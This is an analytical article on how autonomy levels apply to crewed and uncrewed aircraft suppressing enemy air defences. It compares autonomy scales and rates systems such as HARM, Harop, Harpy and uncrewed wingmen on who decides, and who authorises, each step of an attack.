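# Levels of autonomy in human-machine teams that suppress enemy air defences

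## Air defence suppression and the decisions it requires

Suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD) is military action that destroys, disrupts or deceives an enemy's ground-based air defences, temporarily or permanently. Its purpose is to let other aircraft, such as bombers, transports and helicopters, do their work without being shot down by missiles and guns on the ground. Since the Vietnam War, air forces have given the job to specially equipped aircraft and specially trained crews. They now also assign parts of it to machines. A machine's level of autonomy, meaning how much it does without a human decision, varies by task.

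### The parts of an air defence system

A ground-based air defence has sensors, weapons, command posts and the links between them. Early-warning radars detect approaching aircraft over a wide area. Targeting radars track a particular aircraft precisely enough to direct a gun or a surface-to-air missile (SAM). Officers in a command post decide which launcher should engage which aircraft. They receive the radar picture and send orders by radio, cable or data link.

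Computers and communications can join all this into one network, called an integrated air defence system. GAO's *Electronic Warfare* (2001), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, explains that such a network is hard to defeat because its operators can keep tracking and engaging aircraft after an attacker has jammed or destroyed some of the radars. Some networks also have passive sensors, which transmit nothing and pick up an aircraft's radio traffic or the heat of its engines.

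Most suppression is aimed at radar and does little against shoulder-fired missiles. In *Military Suppression of Enemy Air Defenses (SEAD)*, a survey for the US Congress, Bolkcom (2005) pointed out that these missiles mostly home on heat, so they give off no signal that an aircraft could detect, and that they are small and easy to move. He attributed nearly half of all combat air losses since 1973 to heat-seeking missiles of all kinds.

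### Suppression and destruction

Official US definitions count destruction as a form of suppression, but officers often refer to it separately as "destruction of enemy air defences", or DEAD. A jammed radar works again when the jamming stops, whereas a destroyed one is out of action until somebody replaces it. Commanders therefore generally prefer destruction, as Bolkcom noted.

Suppression and destruction are hard to separate in practice, according to *Wild Weasel wraca do walki. Czy Polska zniszczy obronę przeciwnika?*, an article on the Polish defence news site Portal Obronny. The article's reason is that an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radio emissions, may miss a radar and still suppress it, because the threat of the missile makes the crew switch the radar off at the critical moment.

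Kosovo in 1999 is the clearest case of suppression without much destruction. By Bolkcom's figures, NATO destroyed only 3 of 25 batteries of the main mobile missile type and 10 of 41 missile radars, yet it lost just two aircraft to enemy action in 21,111 combat sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). GAO attributes this to the Yugoslav crews' inability to hide their equipment and use it at the same time. But strike aircraft had to fly higher, suppression crews flew thousands of missions, and commanders kept attack helicopters out of the fight.

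Much air defence suppression is non-lethal. Jammers transmit signals that disrupt radars and communications. Decoys are small uncrewed aircraft that look like full-sized ones on radar. *SEAD Operations of the Future* (Speed and Stathopoulos, 2018), from a NATO-accredited air power centre, adds that decoys can prompt the defender to fire missiles it would rather keep, and can expose details of the defence for later attack. Non-lethal means now also include cyber operations. According to General Dan Caine, the most senior US officer, the 2026 US and Israeli campaign against Iran opened with jamming and other non-explosive effects meant to stop Iran's forces seeing, communicating and responding, and aircraft followed (Topky.sk, *Americký generál v tom má jasno*).

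### From Vietnam to 2026

Attacks on radar stations go back to the Second World War, but Speed and Stathopoulos date systematic suppression to the Vietnam War. American crews known as Wild Weasels flew ahead of or alongside the strike aircraft to look for missile sites. Many North Vietnamese operators learned to switch off their radars when a Wild Weasel appeared, which protected the strike force about as well as hitting the radars would have.

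In 1973 Egyptian missile batteries in Sinai stopped the Israeli air force from carrying out its missions. According to the U.S. Air Force doctrine manual *Counterair Operations* (2019), Israeli infantry broke the deadlock after about 48 hours by attacking the missile sites. By the 1991 Gulf War, commanders did not normally let strike aircraft operate without suppression aircraft to protect them, according to a 1996 GAO report.

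Bolkcom collected the share of combat sorties that went to the mission:

| Campaign | Combat sorties | Suppression sorties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam (US Air Force only) | 219,407 | 11,389 | 5.2% |
| Iraq, 1991 (coalition) | 68,150 | 4,326 | 6.3% |
| Bosnia, 1995 | 2,451 | 785 | 32.0% |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 21,111 | 4,538 | 21.5% |
| Iraq no-fly zones, to early 2001 | 268,000 | 67,000 | 25.0% |

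The share appears to rise steeply, which Bolkcom read as a sign of a growing mission. Some of the rise may come from how he counted sorties. His Vietnam figure leaves out about 36,000 electronic warfare sorties and his 1991 figure leaves out 2,918. With those included, the shares would be roughly a fifth for Vietnam and a tenth for 1991. He mentions no such exclusion for the later campaigns. Speed and Stathopoulos cite the same survey for a historical range of 15% to 30%, which fits only the later campaigns, and they give 12% for Kosovo from a different study. The most likely reason for the lower Kosovo figure is that the two studies disagree over which flights count as suppression.

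Uncrewed aircraft have helped suppress air defences for decades. Israel used them to help find missile sites in 1973 and 1982, and the United States launched uncrewed decoys in 1991 so that Iraqi crews would turn on their radars and reveal their positions. These cases make it hard to accept the claim in StrategyPage's *Russia* (2026) that Ukrainian attacks on Russian radars were the first use of drones for suppression. The scale of this use, and who is capable of it, do seem to have changed. Suorsa's *The Role of Airborne Early Warning & Control Platforms* recounts how Iran used missiles and one-way attack drones in 2026 to damage or destroy many of the early-warning radars that protected US forces and their partners around the Gulf.

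### Seven decisions

American officers often describe an attack as finding, fixing, tracking, targeting and engaging. *Bolts from Orion* (Brown, 2019), a student paper from the US Air Force's staff college that argues for autonomous aircraft in this mission, uses that sequence. A division into seven steps works better for examining who decides what, because it separates threat assessment and permission to attack from the other steps. In a crewed mission, the decisions are roughly as follows.

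1. Detect: is something there? Sensors do most of this. The F-16s that the US Air Force uses for suppression carry a pod that picks up working radars and estimates where they are. Planners and aircrew decide where to send the sensor.
2. Classify: what is it? The pod proposes a type, drawing on a library of known emissions that intelligence staff prepared before the flight. Portal Obronny stresses that staff must keep updating the library during a war, since an enemy can alter his signals or set out decoys. The right label can also be unclear in itself: Libya in 2011 used civilian air traffic systems to alert its missile forces.
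3. Assess the threat: how dangerous is it, to whom, and how soon? The aircrew decide, with help from warning aircraft and controllers. A radar that threatens nobody on the day's routes may matter less than a weaker one beside them.
4. Choose a response: jam it, attack it, warn others, fly around it or leave it alone. Planners settle much of this before take-off and the crew settle the rest in the air. US Air Force doctrine asks planners to consult intelligence staff before they destroy a transmitter, because listening to it may be worth more.
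5. Authorise: may we do it? This belongs to commanders, who approve planned targets and set the rules of engagement, the orders on when force is allowed.
6. Carry it out. A crew member operates the jammer or releases the weapon. Some weapons then guide themselves.
7. Judge the effect: did it work? The crew form a first impression and analysts form a slower one. A radar that has gone quiet may be wrecked, or its operators may have switched it off.

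Senior commanders make the fifth decision without reviewing each radar. In its manual, the U.S. Air Force distinguishes suppression across a whole theatre, suppression around a particular target or route, and "opportune" suppression, which is usually unplanned and includes aircrew defending themselves. For opportune suppression, the joint commander or the air commander normally issues specific rules in advance for the crew to follow. This follows from the broader principle of centralised control and decentralised execution, under which senior commanders set aims and limits and leave the rest to the lowest practical level. The Air Force also warns in the manual that directing missions from outside the cockpit is seldom if ever appropriate for this kind of operation, even though modern communications allow it.

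So the fair comparison for a machine is with a trained crew that acts on standing permission and whose sensors already do most of the detecting and much of the classifying. Machines are already used for the first steps on the list, and the dispute is about using them for the middle ones.

### The case for using machines

Risk to crews is the oldest argument for using uncrewed aircraft. US forces flew 3,435 reconnaissance missions with drones during the Vietnam War, by Brown's count, and valued them most where air defences were heavy. GAO, drawing on a 1998 Pentagon-sponsored study, wrote that a controller could take risks with uncrewed aircraft that would be unacceptable with a crew aboard. Losses over Iran suggest that commanders now take such risks. Scanlon (2026), in *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged*, reported that 25 of the 42 aircraft lost or damaged were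 drones. Defense Daily's *Drones May Play Significant Role in Future Air Superiority* reports the loss of 45 MQ-9A Reapers alone, each costing $16 million or more. Later losses may explain some of the difference, since operations continued after 5 May, when the Pentagon says the named campaign ended, according to LaPorta in *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict*.

Removing the crew weakens human control, though, because a remote operator knows only what the sensors and data links deliver. Crews are allowed to attack unplanned targets partly because they may have to do so to save their own lives. That reason does not apply to an uncrewed aircraft, so rules written for aircrew do not automatically carry over.

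A second argument is based on mobile launchers. In 1991 many Iraqi sites stayed in place and kept transmitting. Modern missile units can fire and drive off within minutes, and their radars may transmit only briefly. An uncrewed aircraft can wait overhead far longer than a pilot can, and the 1998 study already discussed the idea of armed drones circling until a launcher appeared. But a longer wait means more time between the human decision and the attack. Someone has approved a type of target in a certain area but has not seen the object that the machine eventually finds there. Weapons can land far from where the person who fired them intended. At least six anti-radiation missiles from the Kosovo campaign landed in Bulgaria.

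Brown reports the view of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that computers can analyse radio signals vastly faster than people, which makes electronic warfare a natural use for artificial intelligence. This speed is a convincing reason to use AI for detecting a signal or adjusting a jammer. It is a weaker reason to use AI in the decision to attack, where the slow part may be finding out whether the signal is what it seems to be. A person with a few seconds to approve a machine's proposal can agree or refuse but can hardly check it, and allowing enough time to check would lose much of the speed.

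Lost radio links are the hardest case, because the argument for autonomy is strongest when people have the least control over the aircraft. Crews on the ground, sometimes thousands of miles away, fly many of today's large drones by satellite, and Brown argued that China and Russia could break that connection by attacking satellites or networks. Ground equipment is also exposed. In *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower*, Scanlon (2026) described Iranian strikes on radars and satellite communications at US bases in five countries. If an aircraft must turn back when its link fails, the enemy gains by jamming it. If it carries on, it acts on whatever permission it had before the link failed, and nobody can withdraw that permission.

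One way to reduce the problem is to move the human closer, because a short link is probably harder to break than a satellite connection, though it can still be broken. In the US Air Force plan that Brown discusses, one crewed aircraft would direct up to four uncrewed ones nearby, which would fly themselves to avoid overloading the pilot. The present version is the collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed aircraft meant to be directed from a crewed one. The US Air Force aims to field 500 by 2032, and its commander in Europe, Lieutenant General Jason Hinds, has named the reduction of enemy air defences as one use for them (Harper, 2026, *USAFE boss shares ‘vignettes’ for CCA drone employment in Europe*).

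This evidence consists of planning studies, loss figures and informed opinion, and none of it shows that an autonomous aircraft would suppress air defences better than a good crew. Brown wanted the technology but judged that fully autonomous suppression carried too much technical and political risk, and recommended flexible levels of autonomy in teams of people and machines.

### Automation and autonomy

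An automated machine carries out steps that people fixed in advance for circumstances they foresaw, while an autonomous one selects among courses of action, within limits people have set, in circumstances they did not spell out. A receiver that matches a signal against a stored list is automated. Software that ranks several radars based on the routes of friendly aircraft and switches targets when the situation changes is closer to autonomous. The boundary is not sharp, because a long enough set of fixed rules can produce behaviour that looks like choice.

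Military writers do not use words such as "autonomous" consistently. Brown calls the F-16's targeting pod autonomous because it finds and identifies radars by itself, and he calls cruise missiles and homing torpedoes autonomous weapons. But he thinks the distinction that matters is who decides to launch. A torpedo may search for a submarine unaided, but a person chose to fire it because they had reason to think a submarine was there. An aircraft that confirmed a target and released a weapon on its own would be making a decision that a person used to make.

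"Autonomous" is thus a poor description of a whole aircraft. The same drone might fly itself home, propose a label for a radar, and be unable to release a weapon until a human approves. The word is useful only when it refers to a particular function, meaning one step of the mission such as detecting or deciding, and comes with a degree of autonomy. Researchers' numbered scales try to supply that degree.

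## What a level of autonomy measures

Many of the numbered scales of autonomy in use today go back to research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could search for objects under water and recover them with remotely controlled vehicles, and how much of that work a computer could do. They described ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. Their original table was long, and most later papers quote a shorter version. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, reprinted the short version in a study for Boeing of how one person could supervise four armed drones. In plainer words, the levels are:

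1. The human decides and acts without help from the computer.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. The computer cuts the options down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer recommends one option and carries it out if the human approves (consent).
6. The computer announces an action and carries it out unless the human objects within a set time (veto).
7. The computer acts, then always informs the human.
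8. The computer acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, and ignores the human.

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft detects a radar that may threaten other aircraft nearby. At level 4, it recommends jamming, and a person operates the jammer. With consent, the aircraft starts jamming once the person agrees. With veto, it starts after perhaps twenty seconds unless the person refuses. At level 7, it starts at once and then reports it.

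Different things change at different points along the scale. From level 2 to level 4, the computer offers fewer and fewer options. At level 5 the machine needs the human's consent to act, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action. From level 7 to level 9, the machine has the same power over the action, but the human knows less about it. The step from 5 to 6 can therefore matter much more than the step from 8 to 9, and averaging levels makes no sense.

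Researchers use the word "veto" in different ways. Mitchell and colleagues use it for level 6, where the human can stop an action before it happens. Other papers apply it to systems that act first and then let a human review and change the result, which is closer to level 7. Level 7 itself only requires the computer to inform the human. Letting the human reverse the action goes beyond that requirement, and only some actions can be reversed.

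For a change of route, it matters little whether the machine asks first or reports afterwards, because a controller who dislikes the new route can send the aircraft back to the old one. Jamming is harder to undo, because the controller can switch off the jammer but cannot erase what the enemy has learned from the signal. Nobody can undo a missile strike, so a controller who is told only after the machine has fired has had no control over that shot.

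A genuine veto may be of little use if there is no time to exercise it. Level 6 covers both a ten-minute warning and a two-second warning, although a person with two seconds to respond is in practice at level 7. People also do not always use a system as its designers intended. In simulator experiments that Mitchell and colleagues describe, users who were told of a coming action tended to carry it out themselves before the computer could, so a system designed to let them veto actions worked more like manual control.

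### A separate level for each function

The ten levels describe one decision, whereas an aircraft on a mission has many things to do. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), proposed rating four functions separately. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, applied the model to military command. The four functions are:

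- acquiring information, for example by steering a sensor and recording what it picks up;
- analysing information, for example by combining several sensor reports into one estimate of where a radar is;
- deciding, which means choosing among possible actions;
- acting, which means carrying out the choice.

A designer can automate each of these functions a little or a lot. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo gave the example of THAAD, a US Army system that intercepts ballistic missiles. It is highly automated in acquiring information, analysing it and selecting a response, but has low automation for carrying out the response, so people keep control of that step. A single number for THAAD would be misleading, because readers could take a high one to mean that it fires by itself and a low one to mean that its crew work out the interception by hand.

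The model came with the advice that designers could automate the first two functions heavily, especially if the software was very reliable, but should stop at a moderate level for decisions involving lethal force or safety. At that level, a human takes part in the reasoning and makes the final choice. The advice differs because a display of distances and positions keeps the underlying data in view and leaves the user to judge which action is best. A tool that ranks the actions makes that judgement for the user, who may then stop looking for options that are not on the list. In experiments that support this advice, wrong recommendations misled people more than faulty information did.

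Analysis and decision are hard to separate in software that assesses threats. An estimate that a radar can reach a certain route is analysis. A list of radars in order of danger is still analysis if a crew uses it to plan a way round them. If the crew simply attack whichever radar is at the top, the list is in effect a decision about what to attack.

The Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), an advisory report on how US airmen should work with autonomous systems, divides the work differently. It treats monitoring and combining information as one function, and splits deciding into generating options and selecting one. This split is useful because it shows who generated the options, not only who selected one. If software produces three possible responses and a pilot picks one, the pilot has made a real choice, but the software has limited it to those three.

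Neither division includes permission as a separate category. In a psychological model, "deciding" means selecting an action, but in an air force a crew may select an action while the authority to carry it out comes from a commander. A machine could select every action and still have no authority to proceed.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate about autonomous weapons mostly uses three phrases instead of ten levels. A human is "in the loop" if the machine cannot act until the human does something. A human is "on the loop" if the machine acts on its own while the human watches and can step in. A human is "out of the loop" if nobody can step in. For a single action, the human is in the loop at levels 1 to 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop at levels 7 to 10.

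Level 7 is hard to classify because a person who receives a report after each shot cannot stop that shot but may be able to stop the next one. They are out of the loop for each shot but on the loop for the mission as a whole. An assurance that there is "a human on the loop" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the human can stop, and by when.

Authors also define "on the loop" differently. The Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist uses it for supervisory control, where a system runs a whole function and a human sets its goals and intervenes as needed. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021), a paper on launching very fast weapons and defending against them, reserves the term for a user who controls only the planning. It classes a user with complete control to start or stop the automation as in the loop. An operator with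 a working stop button could therefore be on the loop by the Air Force definition and in the loop by Cowen and Williams's.

Phrases such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a whole aircraft no better than a single number does. *Beyond Pixie Dust* (Penney, Olsen and Deptula, 2022), a report from the Mitchell Institute, a US air power think tank, expects humans to be on the loop for future uncrewed wingmen, monitoring them and giving directions only when necessary. It also calls for a human to verify and consent to any use of weapons. The pilot in charge would therefore be on the loop for flying and in the loop for attacking, with the same aircraft at the same moment.

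In human-factors research, "out of the loop" also describes people who have lost track of what an automated system is doing and so are slow to notice a problem and work out its cause. The Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist attributes this to displays that give little feedback, the shift from doing a task to watching it, and limited human attention, which can start to decline after as little as 30 minutes of monitoring. An officer whose approval the system requires is formally in the loop, but can be out of it in this psychological sense if they have approved forty proposals in the past hour and stopped looking at the sensor picture.

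Cowen and Williams recommend consent over veto, except when almost no time remains, partly because consent forces the operator to stay active. Because a required click is weak evidence of active thought, they also want displays that show the steps behind a proposal and make the user question it.

### What military scales measure

The US military sorts its uncrewed aircraft into five groups, mainly by weight but also by altitude and speed. Penney and colleagues point out that these groups are useful for managing civil airspace but not for describing autonomy. Several other scales are meant to describe autonomy, but they measure different things.

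British defence researchers developed a scale called PACT ("pilot authorisation and control of tasks") for the cockpit of a fast jet. Its six levels range from the pilot doing everything to the task being fully automatic. At some levels in between, the computer acts if the pilot authorises it, and at others it acts unless the pilot revokes permission. PACT is therefore similar to the ten-level scale, and it measures authority over a task.

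The US Air Force Research Laboratory's autonomous control levels mostly measure ability. They range from a remotely piloted aircraft, through aircraft that can cope with their own faults and replan their missions, to groups of aircraft that organise themselves. A very capable machine that works alone cannot score highly, because the upper levels require coordination among aircraft. ALFUS ("autonomy levels for unmanned systems"), a framework from a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, rates a system on the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from human help.

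Penney and colleagues adapted their scale from the car industry's levels of driving automation, but they give an aircraft several ratings instead of one. "Core" covers flying and navigating, which they rate separately. "Mission" covers sensors, weapons and tactics, and "teaming" covers work with other aircraft. Each rating runs from 1 to 5.

The main boundary on their scale is between level 3, which they call full automation, and level 4, which they call semi-autonomous. Three tests separate the two levels. A level 3 system works in a narrow range of conditions, always gives the same output for the same input, and performs its tasks in the order that a human set. A level 4 system works in a wider range of conditions, may respond differently to the same input, and can reorder its tasks or leave some out. Unlike a level 4 system, a level 5 system can handle surprises, such as an engine failure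 or an unknown threat, without needing a human to solve the problem.

| Scale | What a higher rating mainly means |
|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank's levels | The computer has more say over a decision, and the human has less |
| PACT | The pilot has given the computer more authority over a task |
| Autonomous control levels | The aircraft, or group of aircraft, can do more by itself |
| ALFUS | The system handles harder missions or surroundings, or needs less human help |
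| Penney and colleagues | The aircraft adapts better and places less of a burden on its human leader |

In one of Penney and colleagues' examples, an aircraft scores 4 for flying, 4 for navigating, 2 for mission and 1 for teaming. It could find its own way through changing conditions but would depend on people for most of its work with sensors and weapons. Its average score of 2.75 does not describe its autonomy in any of the four areas.

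A higher rating on this scale is not always better. Level 4 systems may be less predictable than level 3 systems, and a pilot flying close to one might prefer the machine that does the same thing every time. A human can also keep the final say at the top rating. Penney and colleagues write that a level 5 aircraft could respond to an unexpected problem by alerting its human leader and offering a plan for approval or adjustment. This arrangement, in which the machine needs human consent, is only halfway up Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

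### Four things behind one number

The scales disagree because "how autonomous is it?" combines at least four separate questions: how much the machine can do, how much it is allowed to do, what happens when it loses contact with people, and how difficult its working conditions are.

A machine's capability and authority can differ widely. The F-16 has a system that detects an imminent collision with the ground, takes control from the pilot at the last possible instant, recovers the aircraft and then returns control. The Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist classes this as full autonomy because the system completes the function without human guidance. The system has a narrow skill, but it can override the pilot within that task. The level 5 aircraft that requests approval, by contrast, has broad skill and restricted authority. A commander can also change a machine's authority immediately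 by giving an order, without altering its software.

Independence from communication is another separate matter. The Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist observes that a vehicle may be remotely controlled, autonomous, both or neither. Some independence requires little intelligence. According to Penney and colleagues, a current US drone that loses its link may fly a fixed triangular pattern until its fuel runs low and then go home, but it is no longer useful once it starts doing this. A human crew, rather than software, can also make an aircraft independent of communication. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, imagines two F-35 fighters that lose contact with headquarters on the way to a planned strike. The pilots weigh their fuel, the threats and the risk to others, and decide whether to continue.

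The same machine can perform well in one environment and badly in another. Engineers call software brittle if it works well in the situations its designers foresaw and fails in others. Roads have markings, signs and laws, whereas an air defence includes people who try to create situations the designers did not foresee. A receiver that identifies every radar on a test range may do much worse among decoys, altered signals and civilian transmitters, and a capability rating from the test range would not reflect this.

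Two aircraft can have the same level of autonomy but be allowed to do very different things. Visser also describes an imaginary suppression mission in which F-35s fly with MQ-28A Ghost Bats, uncrewed aircraft made by Boeing. The Ghost Bats keep formation, search for and classify contacts, and recommend changes to the formation and the use of sensors. A human commander lets them make small manoeuvres but keeps the authority to use lethal force. A second aircraft with the same airframe and software could fly over the same area with its commander's permission to attack listed types of radar unless the human flight leader objects within thirty seconds. This permission would remain valid if the radio link failed.

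| | Aircraft that only recommends | Aircraft that may attack |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Same | Same |
| Authority to attack | Human decides | Machine decides, subject to veto |
| If the link fails | No attack, because nobody can order one | Attack goes ahead, and nobody can object |
| Environment | Same | Same |

A scale of capability would rate both aircraft the same, even though one of them can kill people without a human deciding on the particular target. The aircraft differ only in what they are permitted to do and in what happens to that permission when the link fails.

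The choice between consent and veto also matters when the link breaks. A machine that needs consent will not act, because no answer arrives, whereas one subject to veto will act, because it cannot distinguish an operator who has no objection from one whose objection did not get through. No human could then stop an aircraft nominally at level 6, and because it could not report to anyone either, it would be closer to level 10 than to level 7 until the link returned. Designers can prevent this by treating a dead link as an objection, though that again rewards jamming. A level 6 rating does not specify how the aircraft treats a dead link.

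Authority may also vary during a flight. Visser uses "delegated autonomy" for decisions that people hand over to an automatic process, which follows set directions and rules when it receives no further input. The Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist wants control of functions to pass back and forth between airmen and machines as conditions change. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo favour a related idea, adaptive automation, in which the amount of help varies with events or the operator's workload. They acknowledge the criticism that this could make systems less predictable. This is a real danger, since even highly trained pilots do not always understand every mode of their existing navigation and guidance systems. A pilot who believes that an aircraft needs consent to attack, when it has switched to attacking unless vetoed, may cause an attack by staying silent.

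### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, argued in 2012 that the US military should stop using levels of autonomy. It thought they had led people to mistakenly equate autonomy with handing a complete task to a computer, assume that a vehicle operates at one level throughout a mission, and treat the levels as a series of increasingly difficult engineering goals. The board wanted designers to state which mental tasks belong to the human and which to the computer, and to recognise that this division changes between phases of a mission and between ranks in the chain of command.

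Jeffrey Bradshaw, Matthew Johnson and colleagues, who study teamwork between people and robots, raise the more fundamental objection that levels describe how to divide work, while the success of joint work depends on how the parties rely on each other. Two people carrying a table each need to see, predict and influence what the other is doing. Making one of them more independent may make the job harder. By the same reasoning, giving a machine more autonomy can make a team worse if its human partners can no longer follow or redirect its behaviour.

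Software that criticises human plans supports this objection. The human decides first, and the computer then looks for flaws, perhaps by simulating the plan. The Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist reports that such tools have worked much better than tools that give advice before the decision, because they do not push people towards the computer's answer. Yet they have no natural place among the ten levels. From level 2 to level 6, the computer proposes and the human responds, so a designer who works through the levels one at a time might never think of reversing the order.

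Research on supervising several robots offers a way to measure this mutual reliance without levels. "Neglect time" (NT) is how long a person can ignore a vehicle before its performance becomes unacceptable. "Interaction time" (IT) is how long the person then needs to put it right. The number of vehicles that one person can control, known as fan-out (FO), is roughly:

FO = NT / IT + 1

If each vehicle can go nine minutes without attention and then needs three, one person can manage four. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this estimate is too optimistic because vehicles often have to wait while the operator is busy with another vehicle or hasn't noticed a problem. They add this waiting time to the interaction time in the denominator, excluding any waiting already counted there. An extra minute and a half of waiting reduces the result from four vehicles to three.

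These times all depend on more than the machine. A clearer display shortens interaction time, and a harder environment shortens neglect time. This supports the view that autonomy depends on a person, a machine and a task together. But fan-out has its own limitation, because it doesn't show who may authorise an attack. An aircraft that fires without human approval needs less attention than one that requires it, so it would raise fan-out.

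Defenders of levels have mostly responded to criticism by making more modest claims for them. Three years after the Defense Science Board's report, the Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist still used levels, but it set them separately for each function and expected them to change with the situation. Penney and colleagues describe their framework as a common language for pilots and engineers, not a specification or a standard. Sheridan and Verplank had not offered their list as a design method either.

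The critics are right about whole aircraft, and a designer who asks only "which level?" will miss much of what makes a team work. Their objection is much weaker when a level describes authority over one action. Anybody can test whether a machine needs consent or only allows a veto by saying nothing and seeing whether it acts. The levels are vaguer for other functions, because it is not obvious what level 6 would mean for analysing a signal. This may be why Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo mostly use low, moderate and high automation to discuss the four functions.

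The crew working with an uncrewed suppression aircraft would therefore learn very little from the label "level 6". It might be more useful to tell them that the aircraft is allowed to jam listed radars unless the flight leader objects within thirty seconds, is allowed to release a weapon only with the flight leader's consent, and loses both permissions if the link fails.

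## Levels of autonomy at each step of a suppression mission

Air forces suppress air defences, or plan to, in four main ways. An aircrew can fire an anti-radiation missile, such as the American HARM (high-speed anti-radiation missile), at a radar. A remote operator can supervise an armed drone, such as the Harop made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). A pilot can direct uncrewed wingmen flying nearby. A launch crew can send out a loitering munition, such as IAI's Harpy, which circles over an area and dives into a radar it detects there.

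The ratings below follow the seven decisions of a suppression mission. Those for detecting, classifying, assessing and judging the effect show how much of the work the machine does. The others use Sheridan and Verplank's levels, which run from 1 (the human acts alone) to 10 (the computer acts alone). At level 5, the computer acts if the human consents. All the ratings are inferences from published descriptions, and those for the wingman are based on a fictional scenario by Brown.

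| Decision | Crewed aircraft with HARM | Supervised armed drone (Harop) | Uncrewed wingman | Loitering munition (Harpy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | High | Low | High | High |
| Classify | Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| Assess the threat | Low | Low | Moderate | No assessment of the particular radar |
| Choose a response | 1 | 1 | 1, if the pilot confirms each target | 10 |
| Authorise | 1, and the crew apply it to each radar | 1, and the operator applies it to each target | 1, and the pilot applies it to each target | 1, before launch, for a type of radar in an area |
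| Carry out | 1 to fire, 10 to guide the missile | 5, with a chance to abort | 5 | 10 |
| Judge the effect | Low | Low | Unclear | High before impact, none afterwards |

HARM needs two ratings for carrying out the attack, because the crew decide whether to fire and the missile then guides itself. Choosing the response is rated 1, even though the crew know about the radar only from their instruments. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the US think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) discuss a similar case, in which a pilot fires at an aircraft beyond visual range and relies on a computer to identify it. They still count this as a human decision, because the pilot considers the computer's identification together with the aircraft's height and speed and the wider situation. That seems right, but it means a human can make the decision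 and still attack the wrong thing because a machine mislabelled it.

The Harop's ratings are easier to dispute. According to IAI's *HAROP* (2025), a sales brochure, a remote operator supervises the weapon and can abort its attack. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023), which collects public information on 24 loitering munitions, describes the sequence in more detail. The Harop flies itself to a holding area, the operator directs it from there and selects a target on a video image, and the weapon tracks the target and dives. But the catalogue also quotes analysts who believe the Harop can home on radar signals and attack without human intervention, which would make it as autonomous as the Harpy.

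IAI's descriptions make this unlikely for the version now on sale. The company lists only a camera-based seeker for the Harop, and IAI's *Mini HARPY* (2025) advertises the smaller Mini Harpy as the only loitering munition with both cameras and a radar-homing sensor. That claim is doubtful, since Watts and Bode list both kinds of sensor for Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, but IAI presumably knows which sensors its own Harop carries.

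Brown's wingmen search for threats and combine what they find into a picture for the pilot, who then instructs them to engage "validated" targets autonomously. Brown does not specify who validates the targets. If the pilot confirms each one, the ratings of 1 and 5 are about right. If the wingmen validate them and the pilot only releases the wingmen to attack, the machine chooses the targets and the rating should be close to 10. Brown probably meant that the pilot validates them, because elsewhere he wants human operators to decide on proportionality, which means weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military gain.

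The Harpy's operators make their targeting decisions before launch. According to Watts and Bode, they choose the area it will search and the settings a signal must match, and it can attack a match without supervision. The operators have decided that radars of a certain kind in a certain place are worth attacking, but nobody assesses whether the radar it finds there threatens any aircraft that day.

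The row for authorisation has a 1 in every column, although the systems differ greatly in how the permission is applied. A commander may give a HARM crew permission as broad as a Harpy's, covering any radar of certain types that endangers the mission. The crew then apply that permission to a radar they know about and can decide not to attack it, whereas nobody applies the Harpy's permission to a particular radar.

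None of the four designs would attack at level 6, where the machine acts unless a human vetoes it. Defensive weapons that work roughly this way are common. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with systems that can select and engage incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft while a human watches and can intervene. The operators of those systems sit beside the weapon and can switch it off by hand if the software fails, whereas the operator of an aircraft over enemy territory has only a radio link.

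### When a human has chosen the target

Whether a weapon rates 1 or 10 for its choice of target depends on what counts as choosing. Scharre and Horowitz call a weapon semi-autonomous if its users intend it to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human has decided to attack. They call it autonomous if its users intend it to select and engage targets that no human has specifically decided on. They also suggest the plainer terms "human-targeted" and "self-targeted".

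HARM and the Harpy both home on radar signals, and the Harpy's sensor and software need not be more sophisticated. Scharre and Horowitz distinguish the weapons by how long they fly and how much ground they cover. HARM flies for minutes, so it is useless unless somebody fires it at a particular radar, while the Harpy can search a wide area for hours. Palladyne AI, an American company that markets the Harpy, lists as an advantage on its sales page, *HARPY*, that a user can launch the weapon without knowing where the target is. Unlike a HARM crew, a Harpy crew decides to attack whichever radar of the right kind appears, rather than a particular one.

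Some critics reply that a homing missile also selects its target, because its seeker picks one signal out of those it receives. Scharre and Horowitz answer that autonomous weapons would then be about 75 years old and the debate about them would be pointless. This shows that the critics' definition is inconvenient, but it does not show that a seeker selects nothing. Their description of missiles that lock on only after launch provides a better answer. The pilot has to fire such a missile so that the intended target is the only one in view when the seeker switches on. A pilot who knows what else is nearby is therefore choosing the target, but this does not guarantee that the missile will hit it. During the Kosovo campaign, some anti-radiation missiles landed in Bulgaria.

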